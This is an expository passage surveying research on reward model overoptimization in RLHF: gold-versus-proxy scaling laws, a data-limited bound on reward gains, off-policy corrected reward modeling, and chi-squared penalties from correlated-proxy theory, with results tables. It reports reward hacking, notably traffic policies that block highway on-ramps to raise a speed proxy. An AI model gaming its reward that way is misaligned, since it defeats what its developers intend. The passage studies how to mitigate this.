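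Researchers often study overoptimization by using a large "gold" reward model in place of human annotators. They train a smaller proxy on its preferences and optimize a policy against the proxy. Because the gold model can score any response, they can measure proxy error that would be hidden from a developer. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) introduced this design in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. As the policy's KL divergence from its starting point grew, the gold score first rose in proportion to the square root of that divergence and later fell. At a given divergence, a KL penalty raised the proxy score but did not measurably improve the gold score.

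The shape of these curves varied smoothly with the proxy's number of parameters. This variation can't be attributed to approximation error alone, because a larger proxy can represent more functions but may also learn more from the same data. Gao and colleagues also varied the dataset size but found no equally clear pattern.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. In their model, each response has an independent, normally distributed reward with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all responses is relevant to a given prompt. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, no policy can improve the mean reward by more than

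σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

M comparisons involve at most 2M responses. If a fraction p of them are relevant, the data cover about 2pM relevant responses and provide no information about any others. The best of n independent normal rewards exceeds their mean by at most about σ√(2 log n). With n = 2pM, p = 0.001 and M = 300,000, this limits the gain to about 3.6σ, and ten times as many comparisons raise the limit only to 4.2σ. Optimizing much beyond a KL divergence of about log(pM) therefore brings little benefit and risks overoptimization.

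In the experiments, a 70-billion-parameter gold model compared a single language model's responses to 1,000 prompts, producing up to 300,000 comparisons. The proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in gold reward. The theory doesn't restrict the reward to a particular class of functions, so it has no approximation error. The good fit therefore suggests that limited data explain much of the pattern, but it doesn't rule out an error from the proxies' limited capacity that would remain with more data. The formula predicts a gain only 11% larger when the number of comparisons, M, grows from 30,000 to 300,000, so an approaching plateau would be hard to detect.

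### Experiments on approximation error

In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) instead attribute overoptimization to misspecification. They argue that when the reward class is limited, the reward model that best fits the original responses is generally not the one that best fits the current policy's responses, even with unlimited data. They therefore refit the reward model on the same comparisons, weighting each comparison by the density ratios of its two responses, and then continue training the policy.

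In a test with two-dimensional actions and a reward network with only four hidden units, repeatedly refitting the reward model brought the policy close to the optimum, while training with a single reward model stopped improving. In a summarization test with a one-billion-parameter model, the win rate rose from 62.9% to 73.6%, as judged by the gold model.

The second result is weaker evidence for their explanation. For the 100-token policy above, the weight of a pair would be about 190 million, so Ackermann and colleagues raise the weights to the power 0.001 in their language-model experiments, which reduces 190 million to about 1.02. They also measure the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the original one. In a single-run comparison, this change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%.

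*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) provides the clearest evidence on approximation error because most of its proxies are handwritten formulas, which involve no sampling and so have no estimation error. In a traffic simulator, for example, the true goal is to reduce commute times and the proxy is average speed. Policies trained on the proxy blocked highway on-ramps so that traffic on the highway moved faster.

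Their theorem uses the correlation r between proxy and true reward under a base policy, such as normal human driving. Rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under that policy. The proxy then equals r times the true reward plus a remainder with standard deviation √(1 − r²), which acts as the data-averaged error. The change-of-distribution inequality gives

true gain ≥ (1/r) · [proxy gain − √((1 − r²)(C(π) − 1))],

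where the gains are over the base policy. For r = 0.9 and C(π) = 5, the true reward improves if the proxy gain exceeds 0.87 standard deviations. For C(π) = 13,800, the proxy gain would have to exceed 51.

C(π) − 1 is the χ² divergence, so the theorem suggests penalizing the square root of that divergence. The table shows each method's median true reward over five runs at its best penalty strength. A penalty on actions compares the policies' choices within each state, while a penalty on visits compares how often the policies reach each state and action. The two penalties are equivalent for single chatbot responses.

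| Method | Traffic (thousands) | Blood glucose control (thousands) | RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| χ² on actions | −1.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 |
| KL on visits | −1.25 | −48.9 | – |
| χ² on visits | −1.15 | −47.6 | – |

Without a penalty, approximation error alone made the traffic and glucose policies far worse than the base policies. In glucose control, whether the penalty applied to actions or visits mattered much more than whether it used KL or χ². In RLHF, where a smaller reward model was the proxy for a larger one, χ² outperformed KL by 0.13, less than the standard deviation of 0.27 across the KL runs. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* goes further by maximizing the worst case over all reward functions with the given correlation.

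A large coverage coefficient does not mean that a reward will fail. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) used a language model as a judge to reward a 1.7-billion-parameter model, and checked all 25,600 answers from each training run against an answer key. Over 100 training steps, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy, and a correct answer outscored an incorrect one about 96% of the time. The answer key made it possible to measure the error directly as the policy changed, without a coverage coefficient. For open-ended tasks, a developer would need people to label the policy's answers.
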